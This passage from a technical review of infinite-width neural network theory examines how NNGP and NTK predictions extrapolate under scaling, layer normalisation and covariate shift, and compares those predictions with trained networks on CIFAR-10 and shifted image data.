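Inserting this into the posterior formulas gives, for any ridge,

μ(cx) = c μ(x) and v(cx) = c² v(x).

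The NNGP mean therefore grows linearly along a ray from the origin, and the variance grows quadratically. The NTK scales the same way, and so do the mean and variance of gradient-trained networks. This scaling also holds at finite width, because any ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c f(x) exactly.

The effect on the loss depends on the target. If the target also scales with length, doubling the test inputs doubles every error and multiplies the squared loss by four. The first coordinate is such a target, and it equals cos(angle) on the circle. In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 90 degrees, the expected loss of one NNGP network on this target at 45 degrees is 0.152 for an input of length 1, 0.609 for length 2 and 15.2 for length 10. The loss divided by the squared target is the same at all three lengths.

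Other targets stay constant along a ray. For example, a photograph still shows the same object if all its pixel values double. With a constant target of 0.707 at 45 degrees, the loss rises from 0.152 at length 1 to 0.730 at length 2 and 2.233 at length 3. In classification by regression, however, the posterior means of all classes grow by the same factor, so the class with the largest mean stays the same, and accuracy can stay constant while the squared loss rises.

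Biases add a constant to K⁰, so the scaling is no longer exact. The constant matters less as the input's norm grows, and the mean approaches a straight line that need not pass through the origin.

### Bounded nonlinearities and the RBF kernel

A sigmoidal unit saturates when its input is large. Far along a ray, almost every such unit is close to its upper or lower limit, and which one depends only on the ray's direction. The NNGP kernel therefore levels off, and so do the posterior mean and variance. If the nonlinearity is at most B in absolute value, the prior variance K(x, x) never exceeds s_b² + s_w²B².

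The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a common choice in Gaussian-process modelling, is exp(−|x − x'|²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. It depends only on the distance between two inputs and approaches zero as that distance grows. Far from the training data, the Gaussian process's posterior mean therefore returns to zero and its variance returns to the prior value.

The table compares the three kernels after training on one input of length 1 with label 1. The test inputs lie 45 degrees from the training input. The sigmoidal column uses Williams's kernel for sigmoidal units, rescaled so that K = 1 at the training input. The RBF kernel has ℓ = 1.

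| Length of test input | ReLU mean | ReLU variance | Sigmoidal mean | Sigmoidal variance | RBF mean | RBF variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.429 | 0.673 | 0.547 | 0.746 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 1.511 | 1.717 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.338 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 3.022 | 6.870 | 0.829 | 1.128 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 7.554 | 42.936 | 0.841 | 1.309 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At length 1 the kernels' predictions are similar, so validation data from the training distribution might not show which kernel will do best on longer inputs. At length 10, the best kernel depends on the target. If the correct value is still 1, the expected loss of a single network is 85.9 for ReLU and 1.3 for sigmoidal units, and a draw from the RBF posterior has an expected loss of 2.0. If the correct value has grown to 10, the losses are 48.9 for ReLU, 85.2 for sigmoidal units and 101 for RBF.

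### Linear extrapolation

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that linear growth also occurs with biases, for networks with one hidden ReLU layer in the NTK limit. As the distance t from the origin grows in a direction v, the slope of the prediction along v approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The constant depends on the training data and on v, so the slope can differ between directions.

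In the proof, the prediction is a weighted sum of features, with one group of features for each hidden unit. A unit's features are zero while the unit is off and linear in the input while it is on. Moving outwards along a ray makes the biases small relative to the rest of the pre-activation, so the fraction of units that have yet to switch on or off shrinks like 1/t. Once the set of active units is fixed, the prediction is linear.

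Some of these features come from training the first layer and the others from training the output layer. The output-layer features alone give the NNGP kernel, so the same argument shows that the NNGP mean also becomes linear. Its slope converges faster, with an error of order 1/t², because a ReLU unit's output is close to zero when it switches on or off.

Any finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it eventually becomes linear as inputs move away from the training data in any direction. Xu and colleagues showed experimentally that this happens almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance.

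The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings they could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which is linear along every ray but not overall. They extrapolated linear targets well under many settings, but only if the training inputs covered enough directions. Errors were much larger when one coordinate was constant in training or when some coordinates were always negative.

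Ordinary linear regression can identify a linear function of d coordinates from d independent examples. A ReLU network needs more, since it can have different slopes on opposite sides of the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that 2d examples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives. The example on the circle shows this if we add two training points, one at 180 degrees with label −1 and one at 270 degrees with label 0. Because φ(u) − φ(−u) = u for ReLU, K(x, x') − K(x, −x') is a linear function of x. The NNGP and NTK means now both equal the first coordinate everywhere. A single NNGP network still has a variance of 0.105c² at 45 degrees and length c, so its loss grows with c, while the loss of an infinite ensemble is zero.

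For less carefully chosen data, they proved that the NTK prediction converges to a linear target as the training set grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. Without biases, this follows because a prediction that is correct at one point of a ray is correct along the whole ray. The same reasoning applies to the NNGP.

Networks with other nonlinearities extrapolated best when the target resembled the nonlinearity. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but they could not extrapolate other functions. Networks with a quadratic nonlinearity and one hidden layer extrapolated a quadratic target, but deeper ones failed because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial.

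### Quadratic extrapolation near the origin

*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies the reverse arrangement, in which the test input is near the origin and all the training inputs move infinitely far away in one direction. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and biases, Kim concludes from a purely theoretical argument that the NTK prediction becomes quadratic, meaning its first and second derivatives exist and all higher ones are zero.

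In this limit every training input contributes the same function of the test input, up to a constant factor, and we can calculate that function directly. Let the weights and biases have variance 1, with no rescaling of the inputs. For a test input at distance s from the origin, on the side facing away from the training data, the NTK is proportional to

1 − πs + 2s arctan(s) = 1 − πs + 2s² − (2/3)s⁴ + …

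The prediction is only approximately quadratic, and only for small s, because its fourth derivative at the origin is not zero. The corresponding NNGP expression, 1 − (π/2)s + s arctan(s), has the same general shape but half the slope and half the curvature at the origin.

### What one layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's pre-activations from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that using it once, anywhere in a fully connected ReLU network, keeps the NTK mean bounded over all inputs.

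The reason is easiest to see when the normalisation follows the first layer. At infinite width, the pre-activations have mean zero and standard deviation √K⁰(x, x), so normalisation turns the covariance between two inputs into their correlation, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the inputs are. Later layers depend on the inputs only through this correlation.

For networks without layer normalisation, Ziomek and colleagues proved that some finite training set makes the NTK mean arbitrarily large at some inputs. In their construction, every pair of training inputs forms an acute angle. Without biases or a ridge, a single training input with a non-zero label y is enough, because the mean at c times that input is cy.

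With layer normalisation, there is a constant C such that Θ(x, x) ≤ C for every input. For P training examples, this gives

|mean at x| ≤ √(CP/λ_min) · max|y|,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on the training inputs. The bound follows because the mean at x is at most √Θ(x, x) times √(yᵀΘ_train⁻¹y). The version printed in the paper has the largest label under the square root, which cannot be right, because doubling all the labels doubles the prediction. The bound can also be far above typical predictions. With C = 1, 10,000 examples and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01, it is 1,000 times the largest label.

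The result also holds for the NNGP. On the diagonal, the NTK is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is the NNGP kernel, so K(x, x) ≤ C as well. The bound on the mean then holds with the smallest eigenvalue of K_train, and the posterior variance is at most C. Therefore, if the target is bounded, the expected loss of a single network is bounded however far the test inputs are from the training data.

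These guarantees concern averages over trained networks. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalisation can minimise its training loss and still give arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on how training selects the weights.

Experiments tested the idea on finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The networks learned three one-dimensional functions: a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the predictions of networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of that range, while those of networks with it soon levelled off.

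The next task was to predict a measure of structural similarity from nine physical and chemical properties of a protein. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the shifted test set contained the larger ones. The table gives R², which is 1 minus the squared loss divided by the variance of the target.

| Model | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
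|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Layer normalisation before the first hidden layer only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Layer normalisation before the second hidden layer only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (a method based on decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Layer normalisation lowered the out-of-distribution loss from 0.69 to 0.50 times the target's variance and had little effect on the loss for smaller proteins.

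In the last task, networks estimated people's ages from photographs, using features from a frozen image network. The shifted test set consisted of people from ethnic groups missing from the training data. All versions did about equally well without a shift. Under the shift, R² was 0.47 with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before both. Using it only before the second layer gave a lower R², but still clearly higher than using none. These experiments compare finite networks with one another, so they support the qualitative effect but not any particular predicted loss.

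Bounded predictions can be a disadvantage when the target keeps rising in a straight line. An ordinary ReLU network can follow such a target, but the predictions of a network with layer normalisation stay bounded, so its squared loss eventually grows with the square of the distance from the training data. Ziomek and colleagues note the same limitation.

They also discuss a 2023 study in which Katie Kang and colleagues found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often revert to the best constant prediction on shifted data. They attribute this to the ReLU NTK being nearly constant for inputs of moderate length in very high dimensions. Many out-of-distribution inputs may therefore lie too close to the origin for linear growth to be visible.

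### Directions that never varied in training

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them have no effect on the training predictions, and the labels carry no information about these weights. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that such weights keep their prior distribution under exact Bayesian inference if the prior treats them as independent of the other weights. With a Gaussian prior, the same applies to any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. If the test inputs vary in that direction, the network multiplies the variation by weights drawn at random from the prior.

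The usual alternative is to train a single network towards the most probable weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. MAP training sets the unconstrained weights to zero, so the network ignores the new variation.

Izmailov and colleagues compared Bayesian averaging with MAP on finite networks. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but computationally demanding. On MNIST, the sampled weights closely matched the prior along directions in which the training data barely varied. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 lowest-variance directions harmed the Bayesian average much more than the MAP network, but the two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 highest-variance directions. In an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was over 5% more accurate than MAP on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy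 was only 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

A very small training set leaves many directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST training images, MAP reached 66.4% accuracy and the Bayesian average reached 53.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

### Does the argument hold at infinite width?

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior over functions converges to the NNGP posterior as the width grows. They also found that each weight's posterior distribution converges to its prior, whether or not the training data constrain its direction. The output bias is an exception. As with gradient descent, tiny changes in many weights are enough to fit the labels.

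*Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) describes a related result, in which the joint posterior of all the weights converges to a standard Gaussian after a change of variables. The information from the training data must then be in the change of variables.

At infinite width, therefore, a weight that keeps its prior distribution no longer indicates a harmful direction. Hron and colleagues caution that we can learn little from their result for weights about finite networks, where it can still matter whether a weight keeps its prior distribution.

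The effect on predictions remains, and the NNGP formulas give its size. In the example with two training points at 0 and 90 degrees, we can add a third coordinate z that is always zero in training. The target does not depend on z, so its value at 45 degrees is 0.707 for every z.

| z at test time | Posterior mean | Squared error of mean | Variance | Expected loss of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
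| 0 | 0.573 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.003 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.016 | 3.160 | 3.177 |
| 10 | 2.701 | 3.975 | 81.768 | 85.743 |

Most of the added loss comes from variance, which averaging over many networks removes. But the mean also depends on z and eventually grows in proportion to it, so a large enough shift increases the loss of an infinite ensemble too. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that the average prediction of finite ReLU networks generally depends on the unconstrained input. The mean's dependence on z is also affected by the labels. With the two extra training points at 180 and 270 degrees, the NNGP mean is exactly the first coordinate and no longer depends on z, although the variance still does.

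Izmailov and colleagues note that Gaussian-process regression usually avoids the problem, because its posterior mean is also its MAP solution. This protects the NNGP less than it seems to, because the NNGP's MAP solution is the most probable set of output weights on top of fixed random features, and those features still respond to z. Only MAP training of the first layer would set that layer's unconstrained weights to zero.

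Plain gradient descent does not remove the effect either. Unconstrained first-layer weights receive no gradient, so without weight decay they stay at their random initial values. At z = 1, the NTK formulas give a mean of 0.575, a variance of 0.891 and an expected loss of 0.908, close to the NNGP's 0.878. Izmailov and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained without regularisation were still fairly robust, and attribute this to small initial weights. Larger initial weights made the networks less robust to most kinds of image corruption.

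They also propose a prior that gives first-layer weights less variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. In the NNGP, this shrinks those directions in K⁰. If the weights attached to z have 1% of their previous variance, the expected loss at z = 1 falls from 0.878 to 0.159.

This prior helps only when the target does not depend on the missing direction. It also does not protect against misleading patterns that vary strongly in the training data. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit in every training image but not in the test images. The new prior lowered the accuracy of a fully connected Bayesian network from 90.8% to 87.0%, because the prior favoured large weights on those pixels.

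## How closely do trained networks match when the distribution does not change?

On test data from the training distribution, the infinite-width limit predicts the loss of wide fully connected networks to within a few percent if one averages the outputs of many networks. For a single network, the prediction must also include the variance. For convolutional networks with pooling, the predicted loss is about a third too high even after averaging. Common training settings such as weight decay can make the match worse. A prediction error under a distribution shift is therefore evidence about the shift only if it exceeds these baseline errors.

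### Three kinds of agreement

A prediction can agree with trained networks in three ways:

- The outputs match at every test input.
- The average loss matches.
- The accuracy is similar.

Matching outputs guarantee the other two, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the correct value is 0 at two test inputs, the predicted outputs are 0.4 and 0, and the network's outputs are 0 and 0.4. The average loss is 0.08 for both the prediction and the network. If the test distribution shifts so that only the first input occurs, the predicted loss is 0.16 and the actual loss is 0.

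Similar accuracy is the weakest of the three. Doubling all of a classifier's outputs leaves its accuracy unchanged but can greatly change its squared loss.

The distance between outputs also limits the error in the predicted loss. If d is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual outputs on a test set, then

|√(actual loss) − √(predicted loss)| ≤ d.

For example, if the predicted loss is 0.0625 and d = 0.05, the actual loss lies between 0.04 and 0.09. The bound holds for any test distribution, but d can be larger on shifted data.

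### Matching outputs during training

The best evidence that the outputs match comes from the 2019 experiments of Lee, Xiao and colleagues, which mostly concern the NTK. In the test described earlier, 100 wide networks followed the NTK formulas throughout training, but they were trained on only 128 examples.

In another test, they trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 CIFAR-10 photographs of horses and planes. They calculated how this particular network should change during training, starting from its own initial outputs. The calculated training and test losses agreed well with the real ones.

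The calculation was more accurate with the network's own tangent kernel, measured at initialisation, than with the infinite-width NTK. At width n, a random network's kernel differs from the NTK by about 1/√n, whereas training changed the kernel by about 1/n. Most of the error at large widths therefore comes from the random initial weights. Using the network's own kernel avoids this error but requires knowing the initial weights as well as the architecture.

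They also trained a practical image classifier, a wide residual network with 1,024 channels, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear approximation, trained the same way. This supports the assumption of a fixed kernel but does not test the infinite-width kernel. Across their experiments, the error of the linear approximation fell with width and rose with the number of training examples. With cross-entropy loss, the error could become much larger late in training because the outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target.

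### Depth and initialisation

Wide networks can still deviate from the NTK if they are deep. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, drew 200 random initialisations for each of many fully connected ReLU and tanh networks and computed

R = E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]².

The limit requires R = 1. At R = 1.01, the kernel's standard deviation is 10% of its mean, and at R = 2, the two are equal.

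The result depends on whether gradients shrink or grow as they pass back through the layers. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the squared gradient by s_w²/2 on average, so gradients shrink when the weight variance s_w² is below 2 and grow when it is above 2.

- Below the boundary, R stays close to 1 at every depth and training barely changes the kernel. However, deep networks become hard to train, and most of those with 20 layers could not reach a low training loss.
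- Above the boundary, R grows exponentially with depth divided by width, and training changes the kernel considerably. Only shallow networks behave as the NTK predicts.
- Near the boundary, the kernel's standard deviation stays below its mean even in very deep networks, but the randomness can still matter.

Seleznova and Kutyniok measured the kernel and the training loss, so their results do not show how large the error in a predicted test loss would be. The results do suggest that depth is not the main problem in the comparison below, because its networks start near the boundary and have a depth-to-width ratio of at most 0.016. However, some of those networks are convolutional, and Seleznova and Kutyniok tested only fully connected ones.

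### Average loss on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed comparison of losses. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, validated on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional version flattened its final layer into a vector, while the other used global average pooling. All networks had ReLU units.

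In the baseline setting, training minimised the squared loss with a small constant learning rate and no regularisation until the networks fitted almost all the training images. The ensembles average the outputs of 64 networks.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one network | 47.8% | 56.7% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, ensemble | 58.1% | 67.3% | 84.1% |
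| Accuracy, NNGP | 58.6% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy, NTK | 58.1% | 66.6% | 77.0% |
| Loss, one network | 0.0443 | 0.0381 | 0.0209 |
| Loss, ensemble | 0.0301 | 0.0278 | 0.0172 |
| Loss, NNGP | 0.0309 | 0.0286 | 0.0231 |
| Loss, NTK | 0.0306 | 0.0287 | 0.0233 |

The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the ten classes, so always predicting 0 would give a loss of 0.045. A single fully connected network has a loss barely below that, although it classifies almost half of the images correctly.

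For the two architectures without pooling, the loss of the NNGP mean is within 3% of the ensemble's loss. It underestimates the loss of a single fully connected network by 30% and that of a single convolutional network by 25%. The difference between one network and the ensemble is mostly variance, which makes up about a third of the fully connected network's loss. In principle, the NNGP's posterior variance accounts for this, but the table doesn't show whether it has the right size, because the kernel losses include only the error of the mean.

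With pooling, the NNGP loss is 34% higher than the ensemble's. Averaging has already removed the variance from the ensemble, so the NNGP's mean prediction must be wrong.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues also tried centring, which subtracts a network's initial function from its output. At infinite width, this would remove all the variance. Centring lowered the fully connected network's loss to 0.0363, a little over half the improvement from ensembling. The remaining variance probably comes from differences between the kernels of finite networks and from the random order of the training batches. Centring had little effect on networks with pooling, which is consistent with the infinite-width theory, where these networks have a small posterior variance compared with their prior variance.

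Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tuned each kernel's ridge on validation data but did not regularise the baseline networks, which favours the kernels in this comparison. In theory, the NTK is the appropriate kernel because gradient descent trained all the layers. But the two kernels' losses differ by only about 1%, so we can't tell from these averages which one describes the networks better.

*Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to Gaussian processes and feature learning, describes evidence that the NNGP's predictions improve with width for fully connected ReLU and tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

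### Why a more accurate kernel can be a worse prediction

The size of the difference between a kernel and a network matters for predicting a loss, although comparisons often focus on which is the better classifier. The fully connected NNGP is 10.8 percentage points more accurate than a single network, so its prediction of the network's accuracy is off by 10.8 points. The NNGP with pooling is a better predictor because it is only 2.3 points less accurate than its network.

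With pooling, the difference is small partly by coincidence. The kernel's mean prediction is worse than the average of the networks' outputs, but variance makes a single network worse too, which partly offsets the kernel's disadvantage. Averaging many networks removes the variance and increases the difference to 6.1 points.

The same distinction applies to the highest kernel accuracies in the study. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues added shifted and mirrored training images and partly equalised the variance of the images in different directions. The best NNGP accuracies were then 62.4% for the fully connected architecture, 73.2% for the convolutional one without pooling and 84.8% with pooling. A fair test of these results as predictions would compare them with networks trained on the same data. Under squared loss, the best networks trained with shifted and mirrored images reached 69.4%, 85.6%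 and 86.7% respectively, so even the fully connected kernel no longer outperformed its network. Part of this gap may come from the approximation that made such large training sets feasible for the kernels.

The NNGP can help in choosing an architecture, even though it doesn't give the trained network's loss. Sakai and colleagues note that its performance correlates well with that of trained networks across architectures. In the table above, the three architectures are in the same order for the NNGP and the trained networks.

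### Training settings that change the match

The next table shows how accuracy changes with the training settings. The first number in each cell is for the standard parametrisation and the second is for the NTK parametrisation, which has fixed factors of 1/√n. Both can represent the same functions, but weight decay and learning rates affect them differently.

| Setting | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
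|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.8 / 46.2 | 56.7 / 60.7 | 80.3 / 80.6 |
| Centring | 53.2 / 51.7 | 60.8 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 81.7 |
| Large learning rate and early stopping | 49.1 / 49.2 | 63.5 / 61.6 | 80.9 / 82.4 |
| Weight decay and early stopping | 49.8 / 54.3 | 67.1 / 75.9 | 81.1 / 81.2 |
| All three (without centring) | 55.3 / 55.4 | 69.0 / 77.5 | 83.0 / 82.4 |
| NNGP, for comparison | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |

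The settings matter most for convolutional networks without pooling. In the NTK parametrisation, their accuracy ranges from 6 points below the NNGP to almost 11 points above it. Weight decay alone has little effect on these networks, but adding early stopping raises their accuracy by a further 10 to 15 points. Fully connected networks stay below the kernel in every setting.

A large learning rate here means one above the threshold at which a wide network stops following its linear approximation. One explanation is that, at such a rate, the network leaves the sharply curved region of the loss surface where it started and settles in a flatter one.

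Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues also tried a penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values instead of zero, which corresponds to a ridge on the NTK. This penalty did not improve accuracy, so adjusting the ridge in a kernel prediction cannot reproduce the benefit of weight decay.

The loss function also matters. In the standard parametrisation, switching the baseline networks to cross-entropy raised their accuracy to 55.0%, 64.3% and 83.7%. A close match under squared loss therefore may not hold for ordinary classifiers.

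Some of the mismatch appears even in the baseline setting. For convolutional networks without pooling in the NTK parametrisation, an ensemble of linear approximations reached 65.5%, close to the NTK's 66.8%, but an ensemble of the real networks reached 71.3%. The gap of about 6 points comes from changes during training that the linear approximation leaves out. The same comparison was impossible with pooling because the linear approximations trained too slowly, fitting less than 90% of the training images after more than 10 million steps.

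People usually combine several of these settings when they train networks. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), notes that practical networks often operate far from the NNGP and NTK limits.

### Convolutional networks without pooling

Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, explain why these networks are so sensitive. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image. Without pooling, the infinite-width kernel compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image. This is also the kernel of a network with separate filters at each position, so sharing filters has no effect on the infinite-width prediction, though it can help finite networks.

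To test this, they treated the three colour values of each pixel as a vector and rotated it, using a different random rotation for each position but the same set of rotations for every image. The rotations make the images unrecognisable to a person but do not change the NTK's predictions, which are 67% accurate. On these images, finite convolutional networks did worse than the kernel but approached its accuracy as they became wider.

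On the original images, accuracy peaked at around 64 to 128 channels and then fell towards the kernel's accuracy or below it. With a large learning rate and weight decay, the best networks reached 78%. Networks with pooling reached 84% under these settings, compared with 77% for their NTK. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found a similar effect of width when they moved the test images sideways, a form of distribution shift.

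The match also depends on the amount of data. Xiao and Pennington trained convolutional networks without pooling on 320 to 90,000 images. Below about 10,000 images, the networks learned almost equally well from original and scrambled images. With more data, their loss on the original images fell much faster, but the NTK's loss did not. A prediction that works for a small training set can therefore fail for a larger one.

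Individual runs can also differ. Five networks with 64 channels, trained with a large learning rate and weight decay, had validation accuracies of 68%, 78%, 78%, 79% and 79%. One run stayed near the kernel's accuracy and the other four were about 10 points higher, so a single Gaussian prediction does not describe both groups.

### Larger datasets and newer architectures

Computing power limits these comparisons less than it used to. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the kernel calculation over many machines and handled up to five million training images. On CIFAR-5m, the kernels' test loss fell as a power of the number of training examples over four to five orders of magnitude. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies gave 91.2% accuracy, and the best accuracy on Tiny ImageNet,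 a set of small photographs in many classes, was 44.7%. None of these results measures how well the kernels predict the loss of trained networks.

At the other extreme, Elsharkawy and colleagues found that networks only 30 units wide had average losses similar to the NTK's. Average losses can evidently agree far from the infinite-width limit, where there is little reason to expect the individual outputs to match.

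Large width does not guarantee a match either. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, trained two-layer networks of width 5,000 on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. They scaled the output so that the hidden units keep changing during training even at infinite width, which leads to a different limit from the NNGP. Kernel regression with the initial kernel did not reproduce the networks' outputs. When training included noise or weight decay, regression with a kernel that had adapted to the data did reproduce them.

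In a small example, *Beyond NNGP* (2026) examines the spread of outputs by sampling from the posterior of ReLU networks with one hidden layer of width 128, fitted to a step function. At one test input, the NNGP predicts a much broader spread than a theory of large deviations from the Gaussian limit does. The example is atypical because the test input was one where the theories disagree strongly, and because the weight given to the labels grows with the width.

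For transformers, direct tests of the predicted loss are scarce. Sakai and colleagues consider the Gaussian limit with infinitely many heads a poor approximation of real attention. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) use the NNGP and NTK of infinitely wide transformers to derive limits on which algorithms such networks can learn. They estimate the kernels by random sampling and assume that wide finite transformers approach the same predictions. Their experiments test whether trained transformers can extend tasks such as sorting to longer inputs, but do not compare test losses with the predicted ones.

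In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) measured the distance between trained networks and their NTK predictions. For ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, the distance fell steadily with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they added a simplified attention step before the ReLU layer, the distance rose and fell irregularly with width on MNIST and increased with width on CIFAR-10.

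Unlike attention in a standard transformer, this step has no trainable weights, leaves out the softmax and mixes each training image with all the others instead of mixing positions within one input. Minoza and colleagues calculate that the network would need a width of more than 10²⁴ on MNIST and 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10 to match its NTK. They use the matrix Bernstein inequality, which gives an upper bound on how far the kernel deviates at a given width. Such a bound can show that a width is sufficient but not that it is necessary, so the measured distances are better evidence of a mismatch than the calculated widths.

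## How closely do trained networks match under a distribution shift?

Only a few experiments have compared trained networks with their infinite-width limit on shifted data. The NTK predicted squared loss well when the shift only changed how often the same images appeared. The NNGP predicted the accuracy of image classifiers on foggy images to within about four percentage points, but the classifiers' probabilities were much worse than it predicted. The most direct test would compare the NNGP's squared loss on shifted data with that of matching networks, but no published experiment appears to do this.

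### The same images with different probabilities

Canatar and colleagues tested their OOD loss formula on fully connected ReLU networks of depth 3 and width 2,000, using the NTK. The task was to tell 8s from 9s in the set of 1,000 handwritten digits described earlier, with labels of −1 and 1.

In the first experiment, the training distribution was uniform over the 1,000 images. The networks were tested on that distribution and on two others, found by searching for the lowest and highest predicted loss. Over 35 trials, the learning curves of the trained networks followed the theory for all three test distributions. In another 50 trials, Canatar and colleagues stopped the search after different numbers of steps. Longer searches concentrated the test distribution around a single image, and the networks still matched the theory.

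This test is harder than it may seem because the search picks images on which the kernel's predicted error is extreme. If the networks made different errors from the kernel, their loss would tend to be above the prediction on the low-loss distributions and below it on the high-loss ones.

The second experiment kept the test distribution uniform and optimised the training distribution for 30 examples. This shift is larger in one respect, because most test images were very unlikely to appear in training. The formula again approximated the learning curves of networks of width 2,000.

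Several features of these experiments limit what they can tell us about other shifts:

- The shifts only reweight a fixed set of images, so no test image is of a new kind. By the density-ratio bound described earlier, a match on the uniform distribution guarantees a fairly good match after mild reweighting.
- In the first experiment, some test images were also training images. With 100 independent draws from 1,000 images, about 10% of the images are in the training set, and with 1,000 draws about 63% are. Both the kernel and the network fit these images almost exactly.
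- The formula gives the loss of the mean predictor. A close match means that the variance between networks was small or that averaging removed it, so the experiments don't test the variance term.
- The results are plotted curves, with no figure for the remaining error.

Canatar and colleagues also studied shifts that change the images, but without trained networks. They added noise to digits until a kernel predictor misclassified them, and included these noisy digits in the search for low-loss and high-loss test distributions. The low-loss distributions assigned the noisy digits little probability, and the high-loss ones assigned them more. When they changed the length of the inputs, they compared the theory only with NTK regression.

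The analysis of inputs outside the training range used a simple periodic kernel in one dimension. According to the theory, the predictor matches the target within the range with one training example per feature, but matching it outside the range takes about 250 per feature.

### Classifying photographs in fog

Adlam, Lee et al. (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, compared the NNGP itself with trained networks. They trained both on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the same kind of photographs with artificial fog at five strengths. The NNGP classifier was the softmax model described earlier, which averages probabilities over posterior samples. The networks also had a softmax output but used ordinary gradient-based training.

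The networks used the nonlinearity, depth, weight variances and output scale that worked best for the NNGP. Adlam and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, training time and width separately, with widths between 64 and 512. The convolutional networks had no pooling and only one or two convolutional layers.

The table gives three measures of performance. The Brier score is the sum, over the ten classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct value of 1 or 0. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged here over the 10,000 test images. Giving every class a probability of 10% would produce a Brier score of 0.9 and a log loss of 2.30.

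| Architecture and images | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, NNGP | Brier score, network | Brier score, NNGP | Log loss, network | Log loss, NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, clean | 57.6% | 60.9% | 0.685 | 0.519 | 2.18 | 1.12 |
| Convolutional, light fog | 56.1% | 59.0% | 0.685 | 0.542 | 1.97 | 1.18 |
| Convolutional, heavy fog | 28.7% | 28.9% | 1.052 | 0.846 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Fully connected, clean | 48.7% | 51.8% | 0.711 | 0.629 | 1.74 | 1.40 |
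| Fully connected, light fog | 47.1% | 49.6% | 0.707 | 0.655 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| Fully connected, heavy fog | 24.1% | 25.1% | 0.961 | 0.847 | 2.63 | 2.07 |

The accuracies are close in every row. For the convolutional architecture in heavy fog, they differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error for 10,000 images. This gap is weaker evidence of a match than the same gap at higher accuracies, because both accuracies are falling towards the 10% expected from guessing, which leaves them less room to differ.

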